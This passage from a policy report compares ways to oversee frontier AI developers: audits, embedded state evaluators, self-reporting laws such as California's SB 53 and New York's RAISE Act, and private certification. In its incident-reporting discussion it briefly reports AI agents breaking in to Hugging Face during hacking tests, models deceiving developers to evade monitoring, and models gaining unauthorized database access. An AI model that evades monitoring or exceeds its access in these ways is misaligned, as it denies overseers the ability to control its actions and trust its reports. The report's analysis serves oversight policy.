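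The bill's standard is demanding. Risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. An IVO would therefore have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about these estimates, and a reviewer who wanted to approve a model could always find more benefits.

The bill requires roughly the access and duration of AAL-3, but not all of its protections. At AAL-3, several accredited auditors would share the work, and someone other than the developer would pay them. The bill requires only one IVO, which the developer hires. AAL-3 also relies on monitoring tools that a statute cannot supply. In its first years, the law would probably produce audits closer to AAL-2, but over a longer period.

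OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits, the first federal mandate of this kind it has backed (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service), so the deadlines in the July bill may change. If the bill hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when a new Congress begins, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

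### Evaluators inside the company

On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would go further by having the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers. Companies choose their own reviewers in Illinois and would also do so under the FRONTIER Act, but not under AB 1. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the embedded evaluators as third-party auditors.

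The bill responds to a weakness in California's existing law, which relies on developers to report critical safety incidents. According to *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), it is unclear whether the past year's incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, met the threshold for reporting. Much of what the public knows about them comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. AB 1 would widen the definition of an incident and shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. An evaluator inside the company would give the state a second source of information when the company misses an incident or decides that it doesn't qualify.

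Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. Evaluators would then have set times to examine a model, and officials could act on their findings.

California's attorney general co-sponsors the bill, and individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind welcomed it within a day. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI policy, strongly endorses it in *RTFB*, a close reading of the text, expecting lawmakers to fix its technical problems. The federal draft, the Great American AI Act, could block parts of the bill. It would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

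Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed evaluators inside labs a month earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He would combine them with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would make embedded evaluators considerably more useful, because an evaluator who needed a month to test a model could report before the company used it to build its successor.

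Amodei's support suggests that at least one leading developer thinks it can work with third-party evaluators inside the company. It doesn't show that the evaluators would find much, and he has an interest in rules that would also bind his competitors.

### What nuclear plants show about capture

The most obvious danger of permanent reviewers is that they grow close to the people they review. Evaluators who work alongside a safety team for two years will come to like some of its members, adopt their assumptions and perhaps hope for a job at the company. Permanent reviewers also end up judging their own advice. An IVO that recommends a safeguard in January will have to say in July whether it works, and may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

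The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dealt with the first problem for decades. It began placing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and extended the program to every operating plant after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A plant normally has at least two inspectors. They have offices on the site, walk through the plant, watch equipment tests and read the problems workers have logged. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit for inspections that need more expertise.

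The program has several guards against capture:

- An inspector may normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years.
- Inspectors may not own shares in the companies they inspect.
- They work for the NRC. Plant owners pay fees to the government, but they don't choose the inspectors or set their salaries.
- Managers from outside the plant visit and check whether the inspectors are still objective.
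- Inspectors can go wherever regular plant employees can, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

These rules deal with money and careers better than with habits of thought. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. The damage had taken years, and resident inspectors had been at the plant the whole time. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that NRC staff had known of signs such as acid deposits but had not recognized how serious they were. People can get used to a warning sign they see every week, even if no one has bribed or befriended them.

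AI evaluators would need similar rules, but terms of two or three years seem more sensible than seven, because time horizons double every few months. Shorter terms would make staffing harder, since each newcomer must learn how the company works and few people are qualified. It would help to stagger the terms so that an experienced evaluator always overlaps with a new one. Visits by a second team might matter even more, because newcomers are more likely to question problems that everyone else ignores.

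AB 1 follows the nuclear model more closely than the FRONTIER Act because the state assigns the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose the IVO, but the Commerce Department would have to revoke the IVO's license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The department would not have to do so if the IVO had pointed out the failure, recommended adequate corrections and been ignored. This gives even a friendly reviewer a strong reason to put problems in writing. It might also encourage reviewers to list every conceivable problem to protect themselves, which would make the important ones harder to spot.

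### Demands on staff

The second objection is that permanent reviewers make continual demands on staff, whereas a yearly audit is unpleasant only for a limited time. The people who best understand a model's risks are often few, and they are busiest just before a release, when evaluators will have the most questions.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to prepare four documents for each regular report: a description of its corrections, a summary for the Commerce Department, a summary for the public and a redacted copy of the report. Two regular reports a year would require eight documents, the yearly compliance audit two more, and each supplemental report another two. If an IVO issued a supplemental report every month, the developer would produce 34 documents a year, compared with two under the Illinois audit. Companies that spend billions of dollars on AI can pay people to write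 these documents, but they would find it harder to make up for losing a few specialists' time in the week before a release.

Permanent reviewers can save some of that time. They don't have to learn the company again each year, and they can often read an existing log or attend a meeting instead of asking staff for a special presentation. Automated monitoring can collect routine evidence without interrupting anyone. These savings are plausible, but nobody has run such a program at a frontier developer for long enough to measure them.

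Staff might also speak less freely. An engineer with doubts about a model may hesitate to write them in a channel that an evaluator reads, and managers may move sensitive discussions elsewhere. A yearly auditor who reads old messages creates a weaker form of the same incentive. Protection for employees who talk to evaluators would reduce the problem, and AB 1 would strengthen California's whistleblower rules. An evaluator could also treat a drop in messages on the safety channel as a warning sign.

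### Findings without a decision

A yearly report arrives on a set day and the directors have to respond to it, whereas a permanent reviewer may produce a steady stream of observations, none serious enough to stop anything. If the evaluator mentions a weak filter in March and the team promises to look into it, both sides may treat it as a known issue by June. Staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant came to accept acid deposits in much the same way.

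Nuclear regulators have partly removed the need for inspectors to persuade anyone that a problem matters. A plant's license sets conditions in advance for running the reactor. If a backup generator fails, for example, and the operators can't restore it within a fixed time, they must shut the reactor down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also grades its inspectors' findings by how much they affect safety, and it inspects plants with worse grades more.

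AI developers have few such rules. The deadlines in the FRONTIER Act force a company to answer its reviewers, a certificate that expires makes a lapse visible, and Amodei's waiting period would give evaluators time to finish their tests. None of these specifies which result should stop a model. Companies could write some of these rules into their own frameworks, such as a promise to withdraw a model's access to a tool within 24 hours if a certain safeguard fails. The evaluator would then only have to establish whether the safeguard had failed, and the company would have agreed to the consequence before a release was at stake.

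## The case for reporting duties first and audits later

California and New York require the largest AI developers to report on themselves but not to hire an auditor. Supporters of this approach think published safety plans, incident reports and protection for employees who speak up achieve most of what an audit would, at much lower cost. They would require audits only once the field has agreed on what auditors should check.

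The case for starting with reporting duties rests on how little anyone knows about the risks. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI, which co-sponsored the California law, told the San Francisco Public Press in 2025 that some harms were already emerging and others were less certain. He described transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy" because the reports would help lawmakers target later rules. A detailed audit standard written too early could commit companies and auditors for years to tests that turn out not to matter. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

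Reporting also costs little, partly because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires publication mostly affects companies that reported poorly or might have stopped.

Some supporters of reporting first do not oppose audits. Secure AI later helped shape the Illinois bill, so its disagreement with the trade associations is largely about how long the reporting-only stage should last.

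### How the laws work without auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It puts its main duties on large frontier developers, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as the Illinois act. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a developer must:

- publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it at least once a year
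- publish a transparency report no later than the release of each new or substantially modified model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone's life or health is in imminent danger
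- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith

The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but the developer doesn't have to commit to using any. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

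These duties can expose some broken promises faster than a yearly audit. The hypothetical developer that skipped a promised biology test in February 2028 would have to state in that month's transparency report how far outside evaluators took part. If it admitted that none did, any reader could spot the breach within days by comparing the report with the framework, about eleven months before the Illinois audit report would appear. If it falsely claimed that outsiders ran the test, it would break the law a second time, but nobody outside the company could easily tell. Illinois requires transparency reports too, so its audit mainly adds a chance of catching such a false claim.

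California relies on employees for that. A developer may not retaliate against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger or a violation, with reasonable cause, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

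*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that safety researchers widely consider whistleblower protection highly effective and inexpensive. An employee sees far more of a company than a visiting auditor does, but the auditor has to look for problems and record the findings. An employee can stay silent without breaking any rule, and doing so avoids a good deal of trouble. The final version of SB 53 also doesn't protect contractors, though the July 2025 draft did.

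New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows the same design. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two statutes have identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. They differ mainly in reporting and enforcement, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes several of these differences.

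| | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
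| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for employees in risk roles | None in the act |
| New duties | Need a new law | The office may add reporting and publication requirements |

New York's rulemaking power fits the idea of learning first and regulating later. If early incident reports lack detail, the new office can require more, including what happened after an incident, without new legislation. It probably could not use that power to order audits. California's agencies can only recommend changes to the definitions of who and what the law covers, though the Department of Technology must do so every year.

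### How earlier audit requirements disappeared

Neither state opposed audits at first. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire outside auditors to assess their compliance. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative staff analysis for a July 2025 hearing, SB 1047 would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to set auditing standards. Critics of the Illinois act now say nobody has done that work.

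Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after 165 companies and organizations registered opposition. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in risky settings, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. The passages the committee quotes from his message do not criticize audits. The veto also blocked the audit requirement, along with more contentious parts of the bill, such as mandatory shutdown capabilities and, as Lawfare notes, liability for catastrophic harm.

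Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they wrote, recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which developers would disclose what they knew about their models and outsiders would check it. The experts thought disclosure alone was insufficient, partly because developers don't fully understand their own technology and partly because the tobacco industry had shown how companies can distort public understanding despite the evidence. According to the report, people who commented on a draft were worried that third-party evaluation was immature, lacked standards and often lacked access to the models.

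State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built SB 53 around the experts' proposals on disclosure. The bill at first had no audit requirement. On July 16, 2025, the Assembly privacy committee voted 9–0 to add one despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, has since introduced the bill that would place evaluators inside companies.

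The July clause called for annual audits from 2030. Auditors would have assessed whether a developer had substantially complied with its safety plan and listed any passages too vague to check. That list would have made vague promises embarrassing, and Illinois has no equivalent. The committee's staff compared developers without auditors to students who grade their own exams. They accepted that the auditing market was underdeveloped, but thought governments should help create markets that serve the public and that a 2030 start gave auditors enough time to prepare.

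The clause was gone by mid-September. The San Francisco Public Press found that lawmakers had amended the bill on August 29 and again on September 5, after discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Nobody in the Capitol took credit for the edits. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff declined to explain who had asked for which changes.

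It is therefore hard to say why California's legislature dropped the audit requirement. Concern about an immature auditing profession may have played a part, but it can't easily explain the whole decision, because the requirement already put reporting first and would have given companies more than four years to find auditors.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a requirement for independent audits and fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul proposed a weaker version after the technology industry lobbied against the bill. She signed the original in December in return for lawmakers' promise to make her changes the next year. They did so in March 2026, replacing much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York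 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The changes removed the audit requirement and the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum fine by 90%. CSIS attributes the removal of the audits to fierce opposition.

New York thus modeled its law partly on a deletion that nobody had explained in Sacramento. By May 2026, opponents in Illinois were using it to argue against proposed audits there. Schweikert reported that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, complained that the audits broke the principle that all three states should follow the same framework. Uniform laws do save companies money, but the shared framework may not be the best one.

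### The trade associations' objections

After the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, Bos (2026) wrote to Governor Pritzker on behalf of NetChoice. In her June 2 letter, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, she asked him to veto the bill or at least strike Section 10(d), which contains the audit requirement.

Bos argues that no one could comply with the act, because it refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" that do not exist for frontier model safety and creates no process for writing them. It also has no scheme for certifying auditors and no agreed audit method. Companies would therefore face penalties of up to $3 million unless they found "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards." She adds that compliance would take money away from research, and that investors will avoid a state where they can't predict the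 cost.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, followed with a letter three days later. In CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), Megan Stokes warns that audits without a trusted framework could become "process for process's sake," with different auditors reaching inconsistent conclusions about similar companies and the public gaining little from the expense. The two letters share a nearly identical sentence about the lack of a "credible or standardized ecosystem" for such audits, so they probably shouldn't count as independent assessments of the market.

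TechNet had raised a similar concern in committee on May 20. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said Illinois would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety compliance without national standards or certifications. She spoke after the amendments that specified who could serve as an auditor, which suggests TechNet wanted something those amendments could not provide.

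Bos's claim that the audits are impossible is the weakest of these objections. An auditor can already check whether a developer held a promised meeting or ran a promised test, since the developer's own framework describes what should have happened. The $3 million maximum applies only to repeat violations, and a company that could not find an auditor would be penalized only if the Attorney General sued it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which the bill covers, both backed it, so they evidently expect to find an auditor.

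Stokes makes the more serious objection that, even where the facts are clear, someone has to decide how many records to sample and which departures from a framework matter enough to report. Without shared standards for these decisions, one firm might spend a month on an audit that another finishes in a week, and both reports would satisfy the law. The public could then place too much trust in the less thorough one.

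Exceptions like those in the EU's code of practice could meet both objections without dropping the requirement. CSIS explains that companies following the code must use outside evaluators for their models unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find adequate experts. Illinois could have included a similar exception for developers that searched and found no qualified auditor. The state would need to see evidence of the search, because a company that didn't want an audit would have little reason to look hard.

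Some industry groups have opposed reporting duties too. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were on record against SB 53 in July 2025, when the bill before the committee had no audit requirement. The lack of auditing standards therefore can't have been their original reason for objecting.

### Feasibility studies in Virginia and Connecticut

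CCIA asked Illinois to follow Virginia and Connecticut, which it says have taken a more deliberate approach. Virginia's 2026 law requires no audits. It directs the state's Department of Innovation and Technology to study whether independent verification organizations could assess AI systems against standards meant to prevent injury and property damage. According to CCIA, the department must examine:

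- the nature and size of the risks
- whether measurable, objective metrics exist
- existing technical and operational standards
- methods for judging whether safeguards work
- what other states are doing
- what overseeing such a system would cost the state

The department will also consider whether Virginia could license these organizations and which agency might supervise them. CCIA cites Connecticut's act as a similar model but doesn't describe what that state will study.

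A study like Virginia's costs little and could prevent an expensive mistake. If the department found that testers got different answers about the same model, lawmakers would know that a licensing scheme might give the public false confidence. Other states could use that finding too.

However, the study is about a harder question than the one Illinois auditors answer. An independent verification organization would judge whether an AI system is safe enough, while an Illinois auditor judges whether a developer kept its promises. Even if Virginia concludes that nobody can yet measure safety reliably, compliance audits might still be workable. The study also covers AI systems in general, so its findings may have little relevance to the few companies that train frontier models.

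Another drawback of studying the market first is that the state will probably find few qualified auditors, because few firms will train them for a service that nobody has to buy. The state could then cite the shortage as a reason to wait longer. Stokes says Illinois should first settle whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would use, how to keep them consistent and accountable, and whether the state should license them. She doesn't suggest a date for settling these questions or describe answers that would persuade CCIA to accept an audit requirement.

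California has moved faster, acting before every question was settled. A year after SB 53, it enacted laws on audit standards and on registering AI auditors. One specialist told CIO Dive that the new framework was a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected. In December 2026, Bauer-Kahan proposed embedded evaluators, about 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, which didn't require even a yearly audit. Outside review can therefore follow reporting duties fairly quickly, provided that legislators return to the subject.

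### The gaps in self-reporting

Supporters of the Illinois act reply that it gives auditors until 2028 to prepare. They also doubt that officials can learn enough from reports alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without strong third-party verification, California may be able to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. A company writes both its framework and its reports, so officials who read them have only the company's own account. SB 53 also doesn't entitle officials to read what a developer has redacted, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies.

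The incidents in summer 2026 tested the reporting system sooner than most people expected. Bauer-Kahan's office doubts that the law clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The law defines a critical safety incident in four ways, and the break-in fits most of them poorly.

| SB 53's definition of an incident | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, causing death or bodily injury | Almost certainly not, because the break-in is not known to have injured anyone |
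| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Probably not, since the law sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, for the same lack of injuries |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

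The fourth definition excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills, so whether the exclusion applies depends on how broadly one reads "this behavior." It probably doesn't apply if the test wasn't designed to provoke deception. Lawyers would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and that their behavior demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A cautious company might report the event anyway, but one that wanted to avoid attention could find defensible reasons not to.

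The July 2025 draft would have left less room for argument. It covered a loss of control that damaged property, even if nobody was hurt, and any unauthorized access to a model's weights. It also covered deception outside a test designed to elicit it, without requiring evidence of a higher catastrophic risk. The committee's amended version would also have required developers to report the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds. New York's original bill could likewise have covered events that had shown an increased risk of critical harm but had not caused any. Its final version has limits much like California's.

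This episode weakens the claim that SB 53's reporting duties already achieve most of the benefit of audits, but it is less clear that audits would fix the problem. Lawmakers could widen the definition, as Bauer-Kahan now proposes, without requiring audits. Illinois's yearly audit wouldn't have helped much, since it doesn't cover the duty to report incidents and might have come months later.

A wider definition would still rely on the developer to notice the event and decide whether it qualifies. That decision is easy to check when an attack on another company becomes public, but much harder when an internal model evades monitoring and only the developer's logs record it. Outside reviewers with access to those logs could find unreported incidents, which is the best reason to add some form of outside review to a reporting law.

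### Carnegie's assessment of "trust but verify"

The most detailed defense of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (November 10, 2026), in which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions advise the state on how to carry out SB 53. They start from an "evidence dilemma," in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench ineffective policies and those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that can inform the next law.

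They call SB 53 "a critical first step" and think more should follow. They observe that in the year since it passed, models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent and serious. California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation favors the law's limited scope but thinks its value will depend on execution, including whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

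The Carnegie study therefore supports starting with reporting duties more clearly than it supports relying on them alone. The people who wrote it know the law well but are not detached from it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the group that proposed "trust but verify" in 2025 and has since moved to Anthropic. Another member of the writing group now works at the California office that receives incident reports.

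They also say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, which overstates what SB 53 does. The law lets officials receive and review reports and sue over violations, but it gives them no new power to inspect a developer or test its models. For now, much of the verification depends on employees, journalists and outside researchers who happen to find something.

The first official evidence on how well incident reporting works will come from California. From January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. If the first summary contains no incidents from 2026, the definition of a critical safety incident is almost certainly too narrow. If it contains several, developers may be reporting more willingly than critics feared. Legislators will not be able to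 tell from the summary how many incidents companies missed or withheld.

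## The case for certification by licensed private bodies

Buyers and insurers usually want to know whether a system is safe enough to use, and certification is meant to tell them. An approved body tests a company, product or process against a standard and issues a certificate for a fixed term. It tests again when the certificate expires or after a substantial change, and it may make shorter visits in between. Developers can find this easier to accept than open-ended review because they know in advance what they have to pass and when the examination will end.

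Supporters also want someone other than the developer to do the testing. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public learned of that summer's break-ins by AI agents only because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta chose to disclose them. But a certifier who examined only finished products would probably have missed the break-ins. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that promotes licensed private verifiers, and Gillian Hadfield is a Johns Hopkins professor who developed much of the theory behind such verifiers.

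### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two weaknesses in current regulation. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and the industry bodies that have the skill don't answer to voters. They propose to split the work. Government decides what outcome it wants, licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving it, and developers must buy the services of one of them. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would cover.)

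They describe how this might work for biological weapons:

1. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff attack models to find ways around their safeguards.
2. It appoints an expert group to license these companies. The group asks whether a company's methods justify high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make certain toxins.
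3. Developers choose among the licensed companies on cost and efficiency, and can switch.
4. The group keeps checking the companies' methods and results, raises its requirements as the science improves, and can suspend or revoke a license.

Hadfield and Clark think governments are badly suited to testing AI themselves, and they expect the guaranteed demand to attract investors and engineers to the business. A private regulator could also hold licenses in several countries, so a developer could satisfy all those countries with one set of tests.

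Licensing private regulators works best where the government can measure outcomes. If self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, officials can see it in the accident figures. Biological attacks are too rare for officials to compare regulators by how many they fail to prevent. The expert group would have to judge each regulator's methods instead, which would take much of the expertise the government was supposed to be able to do without. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical staff and pay for serious oversight. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as warnings of what happens when governments don't.

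Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* adapts the idea into a voluntary scheme in which government sets safety goals and authorizes independent verification organizations (IVOs), and companies may seek a certificate from one of them. To encourage companies to take part, a state could give those with a certificate some protection against lawsuits.

### What happened to SB 813

California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, tested how much protection legislators would accept. Senator Jerry McNerney's original bill let the Attorney General approve private certifiers for three years at a time. Each applicant had to submit a plan explaining how it would audit models, how long certificates would last and which model updates would require a new certificate. The Attorney General could reject the plan but not change it.

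In return, neither the developer nor a company using the model would be liable for injuries or property damage if the model was certified at the time, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for an April hearing. The only exception was intentional misconduct. Each major revision of the bill then narrowed this protection.

| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit would do in a lawsuit |
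|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat claims for injury or property damage, except those for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took due care, which the injured person could rebut |
| January 2026 | Nothing |
| September 2026 (enacted) | Count as relevant evidence, without settling the case |

The May presumption was already much weaker than it sounds, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, and under the amendment any contrary evidence that the court accepted could overcome it. The committee approved the bill 10–0 in this form. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Appropriations Committee then warned of unknown but potentially significant costs for the state's Department of Justice, which would have had to choose the certifiers. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that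 the presumption was gone by January 2026.

Consumer lawyers opposed the original bill as too protective of companies. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, even though their members stood to gain the immunity. They objected to its vague terms and its limits on industry's role in the certifying bodies. TechNet also wanted California to rely on established standards organizations.

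Governor Newsom signed a different kind of law, SB 813, on September 9, 2026. It does not require developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set out how an auditor can qualify as an IVO and how it can lose that status, according to the enacted text published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also convene working groups on standards.

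The law doesn't create a certificate. California will endorse the verifier's expertise but expressly declines to endorse any AI system. In mid-2026, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee was still considering a version with two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and another for systems that go substantially beyond it. These could have supported two grades of certificate, but the enacted law has neither.

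Fathom has continued its work elsewhere. In May 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot program, according to Fathom. Fathom has also welcomed the federal FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO).

### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU has a longer tradition of certification, mostly for physical products. Its AI Act extends certification to "high-risk" AI, which includes software that screens job applicants, grades students or helps decide who receives credit. Before selling such a system, a developer must show that it meets the act's requirements. This process, called conformity assessment, often involves no outsider.

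| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the developer fully applies the official EU standards | The developer, or a notified body if the developer prefers |
| Biometric systems, if those standards don't exist or the developer applies only some of them | A notified body |
| The other uses the act lists, such as hiring, education and credit | The developer |
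| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under those laws, often a notified body |

A notified body is a testing organization that a national government has approved and reported to the European Commission. It reviews the developer's quality management and the system's technical documentation. Its certificate lasts up to four years for systems on the act's list and up to five for AI in regulated products, and the body can renew it after a new assessment. For biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority acts as the notified body.

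The notified body must also audit the developer's quality management periodically, though the act sets no interval, and it may test the system again. If the system no longer meets the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the developer fixes the problem in time. A developer that assesses itself gets no certificate that would expire. It signs a declaration, monitors the product after sale and reports serious incidents, and national authorities can investigate.

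A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model must assess the tool, but the model itself doesn't have to go through this process just because it is powerful. The model's developer has separate duties, which it can meet through the voluntary code. The EU therefore certifies some uses of AI and leaves the catastrophic risks of the models themselves to other rules.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. A package of amendments, in force by late July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed both dates. The new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary standards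 and guidelines before the requirements began.

The EU didn't want to begin without finished standards, even though it has an established network of notified bodies. This supports part of the trade associations' case against the Illinois audit. But the EU kept its requirement and set a new date, which goes further than what the trade associations proposed to Illinois.

### Certifying the company

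A company can have its management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The company must have a policy on AI, assess its risks and the effects of its systems on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside certifier reviews the documents, then uses a sample of records and interviews to check whether staff follow them. A certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit and repeats the full assessment before the certificate expires.

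This is close to the assessment of internal controls in the Illinois audit, and it already works on a commercial scale. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 and has released several generations of models since. The standard doesn't require a new certificate for any of them.

For the same reason, a customer can learn little about a particular model from the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no test of dangerous capabilities and sets no limit on them. The company decides how much risk it will accept, and it can leave out some of the standard's suggested controls if it explains why. It could find that its model might help someone make a pathogen, have the right manager accept the remaining risk, record the decision and still conform to the standard. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products, so a customer has to check its scope.

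The European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality management standard for the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about managing an organization's own risks and objectives, while the act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of other people.

However, *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) describes voluntary standards, which many interested groups write through open processes, as the most promising "second-best" option when ideal regulation is out of reach. BSA, a software trade association, warned in August 2026 that SB 813 could make California diverge from such international standards. Under the enacted law, the agency must align with existing audit standards where practicable.

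Hadfield and Clark object that engineers have no mandate to settle contested values. Everyone agreed that steamboat boilers shouldn't explode, so a private institute could write boiler standards in 1836, but people disagree about what makes a hiring algorithm fair. The objection is weaker for catastrophic risks, since almost nobody wants AI to help with biological weapons. It still applies to deciding how much of that risk the public should accept, which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the company.

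### Can a certificate keep up with updates?

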